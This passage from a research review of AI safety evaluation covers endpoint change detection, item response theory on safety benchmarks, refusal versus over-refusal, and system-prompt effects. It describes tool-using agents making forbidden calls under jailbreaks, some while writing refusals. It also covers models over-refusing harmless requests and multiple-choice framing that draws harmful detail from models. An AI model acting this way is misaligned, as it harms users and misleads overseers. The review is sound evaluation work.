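Model size, rather than updates, could also explain some of the differences, because GPT-4o is a full-sized model and the other two are small. The judge was EmpathyC, a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians.

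### Detecting a change behind an endpoint

Testers can compare versions only if they know when the version changed. A vendor or hosting company can change what a model's name refers to without announcing it, for example by compressing the weights or sending some requests to a cheaper model. Two different systems would then have the same label in the log, and the model would seem to predict harmful output less well than it does.

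Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried commercial endpoints hourly and compared the probabilities the models assigned to possible next words. It identified 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. It had no independent record to confirm them, but one provider, Nebius AI, told the researchers it makes changes regularly.

Many endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for "border inputs", prompts on which a model is so evenly balanced between outputs that a tiny change to it visibly alters what it writes. Repeating those prompts costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

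Output can change even when the model stays the same, because honest providers also adjust the temperature, add default system prompts or penalise repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes these changes from a hidden switch of model by looking at individual responses. A new setting tends to shift all of an endpoint's responses together, but secretly sending a fraction of requests to another model produces a few responses that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write.

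These methods can detect a change without showing whether it affects safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prompts from eight safety benchmarks. Its ability-shift test sends 40 prompts to an endpoint and uses item response theory to place the endpoint on a scale according to its pattern of safe and unsafe responses. The test flags the endpoint if its position has moved by more than the smallest difference that 40 prompts can detect at that part of the scale.

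Among 134 models, the 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs on at least one benchmark. An auditor who doesn't know which benchmark will reveal the difference may have to try several. The test is much better at finding general changes than narrow ones. When the researchers told models to be extremely cautious on every prompt, the test flagged 84% of the runs, and the models' positions shifted by a median of 1.69 in log-odds. When the instruction applied to only one category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, the shift was about 0.2 to 0.4, so the test could miss an update that weakened only a model's safeguards against fraud.

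The response-fingerprint test compares results prompt by prompt. Suppose an endpoint gives harmful responses to prompts 1 to 20 out of 100 in June, and to prompts 21 to 40 in August. Its harmful-output rate is 20% both times, but its results differ on 40 prompts. Among real models, the 41 pairs that the ability-shift test could not tell apart still differed on a median of 1,052 of roughly 5,000 prompts, and no pair of models differed on fewer than 284.

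To check the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 endpoints on 500 prompts each and matched each endpoint to the stored responses it most resembled. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The test also showed no difference between two catalogue entries that appeared to serve the same weights. With only 14 models, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 66% to almost 100%.

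Before comparing versions, an auditor must measure how often the same endpoint gives different results for the same prompts, because its responses can vary even with the temperature set to zero. The disagreement rate also depends on the judge. The median disagreement between repeated collections was 2.8% on a benchmark that uses a classifier, but 25% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness whose judge scores each answer's similarity to reference answers and applies a cut-off.

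One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of prompts. The baseline for that endpoint was only 2.0%, so its behaviour had almost certainly changed while its name stayed the same, even though 33.6% is not far above the 25% median.

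## Large tables of responses analysed with item response theory

Most of the comparisons so far covered between three and 21 models, too few to show how much models in general differ. Two studies from 2026 used much larger tables of responses, one with 192 models and the other with up to 82. Both applied item response theory, a method used for exams such as the GRE to separate how able each student is from how hard each question is. In a safety test, models take the place of students and prompts the place of questions.

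### The two-parameter model

Both studies used the same equation:

P(safe) = logistic(a(θ − b))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns log-odds into a probability. Theta (θ) is the model's tendency to respond safely, which the studies call its ability. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely, so a more dangerous prompt has a higher b. The prompt's discrimination, a, is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

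Suppose a cautious model has a θ of 2 and a permissive one a θ of 0. On a mild prompt with a = 1 and b = −1, the cautious model's log-odds of a safe response are 1 × (2 + 1) = 3, which is a probability of 95%. The table gives the other probabilities, worked out the same way.

| Prompt | a | b | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | −1 | 95% | 73% |
| Dangerous | 2 | 1 | 88% | 12% |

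The models are 2 apart in log-odds on the mild prompt and 4 apart on the dangerous one, because a multiplies the difference between their θ values. The equation therefore allows one kind of model-by-prompt interaction, in which the gap between two models widens or narrows from prompt to prompt. The gap cannot reverse, because both studies restrict a to positive values, so under the equation a model with a higher θ must be safer on every prompt.

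If every prompt has the same a, the equation is called the Rasch model. This is the crossed mixed-effects model without its interaction term, and with the signs reversed because it predicts safe responses rather than harmful ones.

### One scale for models and prompts

Now suppose a is 1 for both prompts. The cautious model responds safely to the mild prompt 95% of the time and to the dangerous one 73% of the time. The permissive model's figures are 73% and 27%. Starting from the cautious model and the mild prompt, switching to either the permissive model or the dangerous prompt lowers the probability of a safe response from 95% to 73%, because either change reduces θ − b by 2.

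Analysts can compare the spreads of θ and b directly because the two share a scale. If θ has a standard deviation of 1 across models and b has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, prompts vary twice as much as models. Only the ratio of the spreads is meaningful, since doubling every θ and b and halving every a leaves every probability unchanged. Analysts usually fix the scale by assuming that θ has a standard deviation of 1.

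### 192 models on eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose tests for detecting changed endpoints appeared in the previous section, built their table from 5,255 prompts in eight safety benchmarks. They sent each prompt once to each available model at a temperature of zero. They then removed prompts that had no usable answers or on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067.

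With 192 independent models, the 95% interval for the variance between models would run from about 0.83 to 1.24 times the estimate. The models come from only 36 developers, though, and 36 of the models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Counting each developer as a single model would widen the interval to 0.66 to 1.70 times the estimate, still far narrower than the 0.32 to 13.9 for a study of four models.

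The set of models also includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and models with one billion parameters, as well as DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.3. Models on a buyer's shortlist would probably differ less.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain why some benchmark results rise and fall together. This part of the study used the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt. One factor explained 47% of the variance between the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

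These percentages do not compare models with prompts. The factor analysis starts from a table of eight abilities for each model, which does not include individual prompts, so its results could be the same whether the prompts within each benchmark were almost equally dangerous or varied enormously. In a blog post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 77% as variation between models "across all the items", which readers could mistake for a share of the variation in responses.

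| Benchmark | Safe or correct response | Judge | Prompts | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing a harmful request | Fine-tuned language model | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing a harmful request | Language model | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering a harmless request | Language model | 1,318 | Refusal strictness, reversed |
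| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity score | 817 | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing a harmful request | Classifier | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing a harmful request | Phrase search | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Phrase search | 200 | Contextual harm |

The factors match the type of judge as well as the subject. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal group, and phrase searches judged both benchmarks in the contextual harm group. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, so it seems more likely to belong with HarmBench than with a test of context in health questions. The third factor may partly reflect which models refuse in words that a search recognises. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would test this.

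The number of factors is also uncertain. One of the study's statistical criteria favours two over three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat it as firmly established only that there are at least two.

### Refusal strictness and over-refusal

The factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness is a general tendency to refuse. Models that scored well on HarmBench also tended to score well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two abilities. Both abilities correlated negatively with answering the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

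Squaring those correlations gives 45% to 59%, so roughly half of the variation in refusing harmful requests is associated with variation in over-refusal. Some of the remaining variation may come from models that are good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A company that picks a model by its HarmBench rate alone may get one of these models, or one that refuses more of everything.

A single score averaged over harmful and harmless requests can hide whether a model refuses too much or too little. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* lists results for 26 models from before 2025, each tested on 150 harmless prompts and 150 toxic ones. The score is the share of all 300 prompts that the model handled correctly, so a model would score 0.50 by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B both scored exactly 0.50.

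However, some models may refuse harmless requests because they misread them rather than because they are strict. Ai2, a research institute, analysed the WildJailbreak benchmark with a version of item response theory that estimates several abilities at once. It found that results on the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety, while results on the harmless ones were more closely associated with general reasoning.

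### Six benchmarks and the safest models

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. They collected new responses for two of the benchmarks, both multiple-choice tests, and took existing responses for the other four from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) started with 24 models.

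On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts, but their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues note that two models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of θ.

On 1,000 prompts, one of those models would give 43 unsafe responses and the other would give one. That is a difference of 3.8 in log-odds before item response theory adjusts for which prompts each model failed on.

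The exact position of the safest models is uncertain, however. One unsafe response in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 0.56%, and a second would double the estimate. Judge errors also matter more at such low rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless responses, a model that never produced anything harmful would appear to do so about five times in 1,000.

#### Ranking models with a few prompts

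Spagliardi and colleagues also tested whether a few prompts could replace a whole benchmark. In an adaptive test, software starts with a rough estimate of a model's θ and picks the prompt with the highest value of

a² × P(safe) × [1 − P(safe)]

This favours prompts that separate models sharply and that the model being tested has about an even chance of failing. The software records the response, updates the estimate of θ and picks the next prompt, so different models receive different prompts.

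On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 were enough to rank ten models not used to fit the equation. The average correlation with the full benchmark's ranking was 0.91. Six random prompts gave 0.73, and 38 random prompts gave 0.93. On HarmBench, 17 random prompts did slightly better than 17 adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached a correlation of 0.90 after 3,000 prompts, while random selection reached it with about 556.

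A short test can put many models in the wrong order and still reach a rank correlation of 0.90. If a test of ten models swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would be 0.94. Such a test could tell the safest models from the least safe, but could not reliably rank two models of similar safety.

Prompt effects largely cancel when every model gets the same prompts, so these results do not mean that prompts matter little. When models get different prompts, the ranking is fair only because the equation corrects for each prompt's difficulty.

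### Comparing the spread of difficulties with the spread of models

Both studies estimated a difficulty, b, for every prompt, so either could have compared the spread of b with the spread of θ. Neither paper reports that comparison or gives a standard deviation for b. Spagliardi and colleagues plot the difficulties for each benchmark but do not summarise them numerically. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their fitted values, so other researchers could make the comparison.

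The standard deviation of b alone could be misleading. Suppose a model with θ = 0 responds safely to each of two prompts 73% of the time. If a is 1 for one prompt and 0.1 for the other, their difficulties are −1 and −10. The prompts are equally dangerous for that model, but the second has an extreme difficulty because responses to it depend so little on θ. A few prompts like this could make prompts seem to vary far more than they do. Comparing the log-odds that the equation predicts, which take a into account, would be safer.

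The fitting procedure can bias the comparison in the other direction. Spagliardi and colleagues began by assuming that θ and b both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The data can override this assumption more easily for models than for prompts, because each model answers many prompts but each prompt has at most 82 responses.

As a rough calculation, suppose a is 1 and 95% of responses are safe. The assumption then gets about 2% of the weight in estimating θ for a model that answers 1,000 prompts, but about 21% of the weight in estimating b for a prompt that 77 models answer. It therefore pulls the estimated difficulties together more strongly than the estimated abilities, which makes prompts seem to vary less.

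#### Dropping unanimous prompts

Removing prompts on which all models agree makes prompts seem to vary less, but analysts using item response theory have a technical reason to do it. If every model responds safely to a prompt, the data place no lower limit on its difficulty, b, and the best-fitting value is minus infinity.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 prompts, or 3.6% of the total. If difficulties are normally distributed and the removed prompts were the easiest, removing them would lower the variance in difficulty by about 15%. This bias is modest, and it may be smaller because some of the 188 were removed for lack of usable answers.

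The bias can be much larger in a small study. Suppose every model has a 1% chance of responding harmfully to a certain prompt. A study of four models would drop the prompt 96% of the time because all four would respond safely, while a study of 192 models would drop it only 15% of the time. Two studies could therefore start with the same prompts, apply the same rule and report different prompt effects because they tested different numbers of models.

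Difficulty also depends on which models were tested. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their values describe a particular group of models rather than fixed properties of the prompts. A prompt that was difficult for models in 2024 may be easy for newer ones, so its b would need to be re-estimated.

### Whether models fail on the same prompts

A prompt's record with existing models should help predict how a new model will respond if models tend to fail on the same prompts. The record is less useful if each model has its own weak points, even when prompts differ greatly in how dangerous they are on average.

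Item discrimination (a) gives some indication of how well a failure identifies the model that produced it. If a is 3, a model with θ one unit above a prompt's difficulty responds safely 95% of the time and a model one unit below does so 5% of the time, so a failure almost always comes from the less safe model. If a is 0.3, the figures are 57% and 43%, and a failure is only weak evidence of which model produced it.

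Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination (a) varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues found that most AIR-Bench prompts had low discrimination and a few had very high discrimination, while discrimination varied less among the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. So a model's overall safety has little to do with whether it fails on many of the individual AIR-Bench prompts.

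Discrimination doesn't capture every difference between models. Both studies force a to be positive, so a prompt on which safer models fail more often would get a value near zero rather than a negative one. The highest values are also partly due to chance. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that reduce extreme values raised this to 76%.

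#### Public tables at Stanford

Anyone can examine this question using Stanford AIMS Lab's public *Measurement Data Bank*, which contains 92.1 million responses from 270 benchmarks, including several on safety. For some of these, the lab has fitted a Rasch model to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the other 20%.

The lab reports the accuracy of these predictions as an AUC, the probability that the fitted equation gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The table shows the results from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, *XSTest* and *SORRY-Bench*.

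| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Responses | AUC on fitted responses | AUC on held-out responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 81 | 400 | 32,400 | 0.933 | 0.924 |
| XSTest | 81 | 450 | 36,450 | 0.924 | 0.899 |
| SORRY-Bench | 31 | 450 | 7,200 | 0.922 | 0.883 |

The Rasch model predicts responses well, even though it has no interaction between language model and prompt. XSTest mixes harmless requests with unsafe ones, so a single θ for each language model may suit it less well. SORRY-Bench has only 16 responses per prompt, spread over 19 conditions such as slang and role play, which probably explains why prediction accuracy on held-out responses falls most for this benchmark.

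The AUC can also give a rough estimate of how much variation is left for the interaction. If half the responses are unsafe and the log-odds are normally distributed,

AUC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(√(R/2))

where R is the share of variance on the latent scale that models and prompts explain together. HarmBench's 0.924 gives an R of about 76%, leaving about a quarter for the interaction and chance combined. The result is nearly the same if only a fifth of the responses are unsafe.

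This does not show how much of the 76% comes from the models and how much from the prompts. Large differences between models could produce a high AUC even if all the prompts were equally dangerous. Fitting the table once with only the models and once with only the prompts would help separate their contributions, but Stanford's pages do not report those fits. The held-out responses also come from models and prompts that appear elsewhere in the fitted data, so the AUC is weak evidence of how well the method would predict responses for new models or prompts.

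#### What a single run hides

In the HarmBench table and the study of 192 models, each model answered each prompt only once, so neither table can be used to separate the interaction between model and prompt from chance.

The reruns that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to audit endpoints allow a rough estimate. Pairs of models with indistinguishable abilities disagreed on a median of 1,052 prompts, while the median endpoint disagreed with itself on 25% of TruthfulQA and 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer. If the other six benchmarks resemble Do-Not-Answer, chance would account for about

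817 × 0.25 + 4,250 × 0.028 = 323

of the 1,052 disagreements. Two endpoints in the study disagreed with themselves more often, on about 10% of prompts. Using 10% instead of 2.8% raises the estimate to 629. By this calculation, between 40% and 70% of the disagreements would be stable differences between models of similar overall safety. That is a model-by-prompt interaction.

Broad traits explain only some of these differences. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted equations that gave each model several θ values, which allows one model to be safer on some prompts and less safe on others. They tested each version on models left out of the fitting. The equation gave the responses that occurred an average probability of 66% with one θ and 68% with three, calculated as geometric means from the published likelihoods.

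The improvement is far too large to be due to chance across 677,370 responses, but it is small for any single response. Much of the interaction may therefore come from particular pairings of model and prompt rather than from a general weakness such as leniency about fraud. If so, a model's past failures would do little to help predict which new prompts it will fail on, beyond what can be predicted from its overall record and the danger of those prompts.

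## Experiments that keep the request and change its setting

The response tables in the previous section compare different requests, mostly in the same setting. A company deploying a model can't choose what users ask, but it writes the system prompt and decides what form the answer must take. Experiments that send the same requests in different settings show how much those decisions matter. They also give firmer evidence about causes, because the researcher changes the setting and keeps the request the same.

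### Discriminability and criterion

A system prompt can reduce harmful output by making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more requests of all kinds. Gupta and Tanwisuth distinguish these effects using signal detection theory, a method long used in psychology.

The method needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Then

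d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall tendency to answer rather than refuse, so a lower c means more refusals. The table shows an invented model before and after two changes.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
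|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Readier to refuse | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

With either change, the share of unsafe requests that the model fails to refuse falls from 16% to 7%. But the first change nearly doubles refusals of harmless requests, while the second more than halves them. A test with only harmful requests would not show this difference. The criterion is close to what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness.

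### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts, with three wordings for each combination of eight prompt families and three levels of clarity. In the family that encourages refusal, for example, vague prompts contain only an instruction to put safety first, explicit ones describe which requests to refuse, and the clearest ones add instructions for doubtful cases. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every system prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests each, because of the cost.

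The analysis fits one regression to d′ and another to c, with the model, the prompt family and the clarity level as predictors. The paper reports partial eta squared, which is not a share of the total variation. The shares in the table do not appear in the paper but follow from its F values and degrees of freedom. For the models' share of the variation in c, the calculation is

(12 × 395.0) / (12 × 395.0 + 7 × 16.61 + 2 × 33.67 + 290) = 91%

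| Source | Partial eta squared, d′ | Share of total, d′ | Partial eta squared, c | Share of total, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 91% | 0.942 | 91% |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 1% | 0.286 | 2% |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.1% | 0.188 | 1% |
| Remainder | | 8% | | 6% |

Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude that system prompts affect the criterion more than discriminability, and the figures support this. But the choice of model affected both far more than the system prompt did.

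For a model with the average d′ of about 2.4, switching from the family that urges direct answers to the one that urges refusal would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81%, and of safe requests from 4% to 7%. The gap is larger between two models that responded to all 850 requests, if both are given the average c. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with a d′ of 0.98, would refuse 52% of unsafe requests and 18% of safe ones, while Gemma 4 31B, with a d′ of 3.02, would refuse 86% and 3%.

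All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal system prompts than under the direct-answer ones. More detailed instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for the most detailed, with no reliable change in d′. A deployer who spells out the rules should therefore expect more refusals of both kinds of request.

Other behaviour changed more than refusal did. Prompts that urged clarification raised the share of responses that included a clarifying question from 32% to 47%. The signal detection analysis does not capture this change because it counts both clarifying questions and full compliance as "not a refusal".

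### What the 91% leaves out

The analysis can't compare how well the model and the request predict harmful output. Each of its 312 data points summarises one model's responses to all the requests under one prompt family and one clarity level. The 91% figure therefore leaves out differences between requests.

The system prompts were also mild. None of the 72 tells the model to set safety aside, and even the most detailed direct-answer prompts tell it to refuse or avoid answering harmful requests. Including hostile instructions would have increased the prompts' share of the variation in c. But because variance grows with the square of an effect, the eight prompt families would need to differ about 6.4 times as much as they did to match the models' share.

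The 13 models, by contrast, range from one with 4 billion parameters to frontier commercial models, and four of them date from 2024. They probably differ more from one another than the models a buyer would shortlist.

The results for the commercial models are the least certain. Only eight of the requests that all 13 models responded to are unsafe. By the paper's formulas, a model that always answered just one of those eight would have a d′ about 1.3 lower than a model that refused all eight, if both treated safe requests the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ is 4.08, GPT-6 Astra's is 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5's is 2.88, so a single request could account for the gap between any two of them.

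The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and it was given each response without the request. One person labelled 105 responses from the commercial models and agreed with the final automated labels on 69% of them. Most of the disagreements were about "safe help", which the judge usually labelled as compliance. Those errors do not affect d′ or c, since neither label is a refusal. Of the 21 responses that the person labelled as refusals, the judge labelled 18 the same way. Nobody checked the judge's labels for the ten open-weight models by hand.

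The remainder includes any interaction between model and system prompt. For c, the remainder is 6%, while prompt family and clarity together account for about 3.5%. Differences in how models react to a system prompt could therefore matter more than the prompt's average effect.

### Agents with access to tools

System prompts had much larger effects in an experiment on agents. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for looking up and exporting records in six fields, such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Users then asked for data that the agent was not allowed to access, usually with a jailbreak. Every system prompt described the agent's job. One version added nothing else, another told the agent to check that each action was authorised, and the third told it to call the relevant tools before responding.

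The table gives the percentage of interactions in which the agent attempted no forbidden tool call. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, determined which calls were forbidden.

| Model | Neutral | Told to check authorisation | Told to use tools first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
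| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 16% to 73% on the same requests, a change of 1.6 on the z scale. That is 6.4 times the range between the highest and lowest c among the eight families in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but effects large enough to rival the differences between models clearly occur.

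Measured by sums of squares, the models account for 51% of the variation in the 18 rates, the system prompts for 33% and the interaction for 15%. Without Claude, the models account for only 2%, the system prompts for 68% and the interaction for 30%. A company choosing among the other five models would have gained far more from rewriting its system prompt than from switching models.

#### Why Claude stood out

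Under the neutral prompt, Claude called no tools in 74% of interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among interactions with at least one tool call, the six models' safe rates ranged only from 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira infer that most of the difference between models comes from how readily they use tools rather than how well they judge which calls to make.

That inference may go too far, because an agent that recognises a forbidden request can refuse by not calling a tool, and the comparison excludes those cases. For a model that refused well, the comparison would then count mostly failures, so the model could look no better than the others. Claude's completion rate on the study's legitimate control tasks would help show whether it was refusing forbidden requests or avoiding tools in general.

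Tool avoidance explains DeepSeek's results more convincingly. Telling the models to use tools first raised DeepSeek's safe rate from 21% to 50% but made the other five models less safe. DeepSeek responded to the instruction by using tools less, and the share of its interactions with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira do not know why, and a deployer could not have predicted this response from the other models' behavior.

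#### Requests and refusals

The field that a request came from mattered about as much as the system prompt. Under the neutral prompt, the average safe rate was 20% in education and 56% in human resources, a gap of 36 points. The averages for the three system prompts were 36%, 65% and 34%, a gap of 31 points between the highest and lowest. Cartagena and Teixeira's figures show several reversals in the order of difficulty among the fields, although they write that no model reverses it. For instance, GPT-5.2 was safer on infrastructure than on pharmaceuticals or finance, whereas the models on average were less safe on infrastructure.

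The experiment also shows that measured harm can depend heavily on whether tool calls count as output. When instructed to use tools first, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times, but in 211 of those cases it had already attempted a forbidden call. A judge who read only the text would have marked all 266 as safe.

### Judging an action and taking it

A request's setting includes the kind of answer the model has to give. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety-relevant fact has the same influence on a model's verdict about an action as on its decision to take that action. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take a specific action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ in a single fact, such as whether company policy permits or forbids the upload.

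The researchers gave six models each situation in three forms. In the first, the model gave a verdict of "allow" or "block". In the second, it had to take the proposed action or stop. In the third, it carried on with the task and could take the proposed action, do something else or stop. They measured sensitivity, meaning how many percentage points the changed fact moved the model's choice in the safe direction.

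| Model | Verdict | Take the action or stop | Carry on freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73 | 68 | 42 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 71 | 46 | 40 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59 | 36 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55 | 28 | 20 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 54 | 45 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53 | 41 | 11 |

Every model was most sensitive when asked for a verdict and least sensitive when free to continue. GLM blocked 59% of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict but took 98% of them when free to continue. It ranks third of the six models on verdicts and last on free action, so a buyer who relied on verdicts would have greatly overestimated its safety.

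In this table, the form of the answer accounts for 58% of the variation in sensitivity, the model for 31% and their interaction for 11%, based on sums of squares. Sensitivity is not a harmful-output rate, because a model would have a sensitivity of zero whether it took every action, safe or unsafe, or took none.

The models' weak points also changed with the setting. The researchers divided the facts into four types, such as whether the user had authorisation and whether the action had a damaging effect. Across the 24 combinations of model and type, verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the take-it-or-stop form but only 0.47 with free action.

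Unlike the third form, the second frames the step as a decision and removes the alternatives. A follow-up experiment varied these two changes separately. Framing the step as a decision raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8 to 29 points. Removing the alternatives raised it by 20 points for DeepSeek but lowered it by 6 for Gemma, even though the models chose an alternative in only 111 of 43,200 responses. An engineer could reasonably expect the decision framing to help with a new model, but would have to test the effect of removing the alternatives.

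### Harmful requests as multiple-choice questions

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harmful output directly. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, translated them into English and put each one to 14 models in seven formats. The formats range from an open question to multiple-choice questions in which every option is harmful and none lets the model decline. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people decided the cases where different versions of its instructions led to different verdicts.

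The strict measure counts only responses with concrete, usable harmful detail. Averaged over the models, the share of such responses rose from about 5% for open questions to 53% in Chinese and 52% in English for the most effective format. It was lower, at 32% in Chinese and 44% in English, for the format that asked for the most elaboration.

The effect of changing the format also differed between models. By the broader measure, which includes endorsing a harmful option without giving usable detail, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both had rates of about zero on open questions in Chinese. In the most effective format, GPT-5's rate was 2% and DeepSeek's was 72%. A test with only open questions would have found the two equally safe.

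This experiment changes more than the setting, because the harmful options add content that the open question lacks. When the researchers removed the options but kept the rest of the wording, the rate for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell from 31% to 9%. When they replaced the harmful options with harmless ones, the rates of four models on the strict measure, which had ranged from 27% to 71%, fell to 2% or less. The formats also differ in how much elaboration they require, so the researchers can't attribute the rise to any one feature.

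The source of the questions mattered even more for some models. Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate was 6% on human-written Chinese questions and almost 100% on Chinese questions written by GPT-5. GPT-5's rate rose from 2% to 83%. The researchers used only the broader measure for these questions and suggest that the generated ones may be closer to the boundary of what is harmful. Some of the rise may therefore come from milder content that models had less reason to refuse.

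In English, adding an option to decline cut DeepSeek's rate from 97% to 7% and Qwen3-Max's from 66% to 1%. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B, another model from 2024, fell only from 70% to 65%. A deployer who controls the answer format can therefore remove most of the risk with some models but very little with others.

### Political personas

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) report the largest share of variance explained by the setting, in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. Each of seven models answered a questionnaire of 70 political statements ten times with an ordinary system prompt and ten times under each of 12 personas, such as a revolutionary leftist or a hardline authoritarian, for a total of 63,700 responses. The system prompt explained 88% of the variance in economic position and 93% in social position. Model identity explained 2.5% and 0.7%, and the interaction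 between model and prompt explained 8% and 5%.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the system prompt's share is high partly because they designed the personas to span the political spectrum. They consider the models' low share more informative, because a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. But more extreme personas would also shrink the models' share, even if the models differed by the same amount.

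Political opinions may also be easier to change than safeguards. Vendors train models to refuse harmful requests regardless of the system prompt, but a model breaks no rule if it argues for low taxes when instructed to. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a system prompt would change harmful output.

Even for political opinions, the share varies widely between studies. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) varied the model's assigned persona as well as the user's identity and opinions. The persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variance in each of five models' positions. Another audit, which Bućan and colleagues discuss, kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, and model identity explained more than 90% of the variance.

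## How to run a test that could answer the question

None of the studies described so far combined many vendors, repeated runs and several judges. A test with all three could compare the effects of model and prompt more reliably. Its designers would have to make most decisions before collecting data, because the choice of models and prompts can determine the result.

### Define the models and the prompts

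Chouldechova and colleagues recommend settling three things before comparing attack success rates: what counts as a harmful response, which population of requests the test represents, and the conditions of the attack. The conditions include how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker developed the prompts on the model under test or on another one. They say that comparing rates without matching definitions is like judging a drug by comparing two-year survival among treated patients with three-year survival among untreated patients.

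Researchers who compare models with prompts also need to define the population of models, such as all models on sale on a certain date, and what they mean by prompt content. They can measure prompt content in more than one of the four senses set out earlier, but they should say in advance which one the main result concerns.

The designers must also decide whether they want to know about only the prompts in the test or about a wider population of prompts. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the test questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy". In its analysis of 22 language models, the uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. A claim about prompts in general needs these wider intervals, because two models can differ clearly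 on a fixed set of questions while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains weak.

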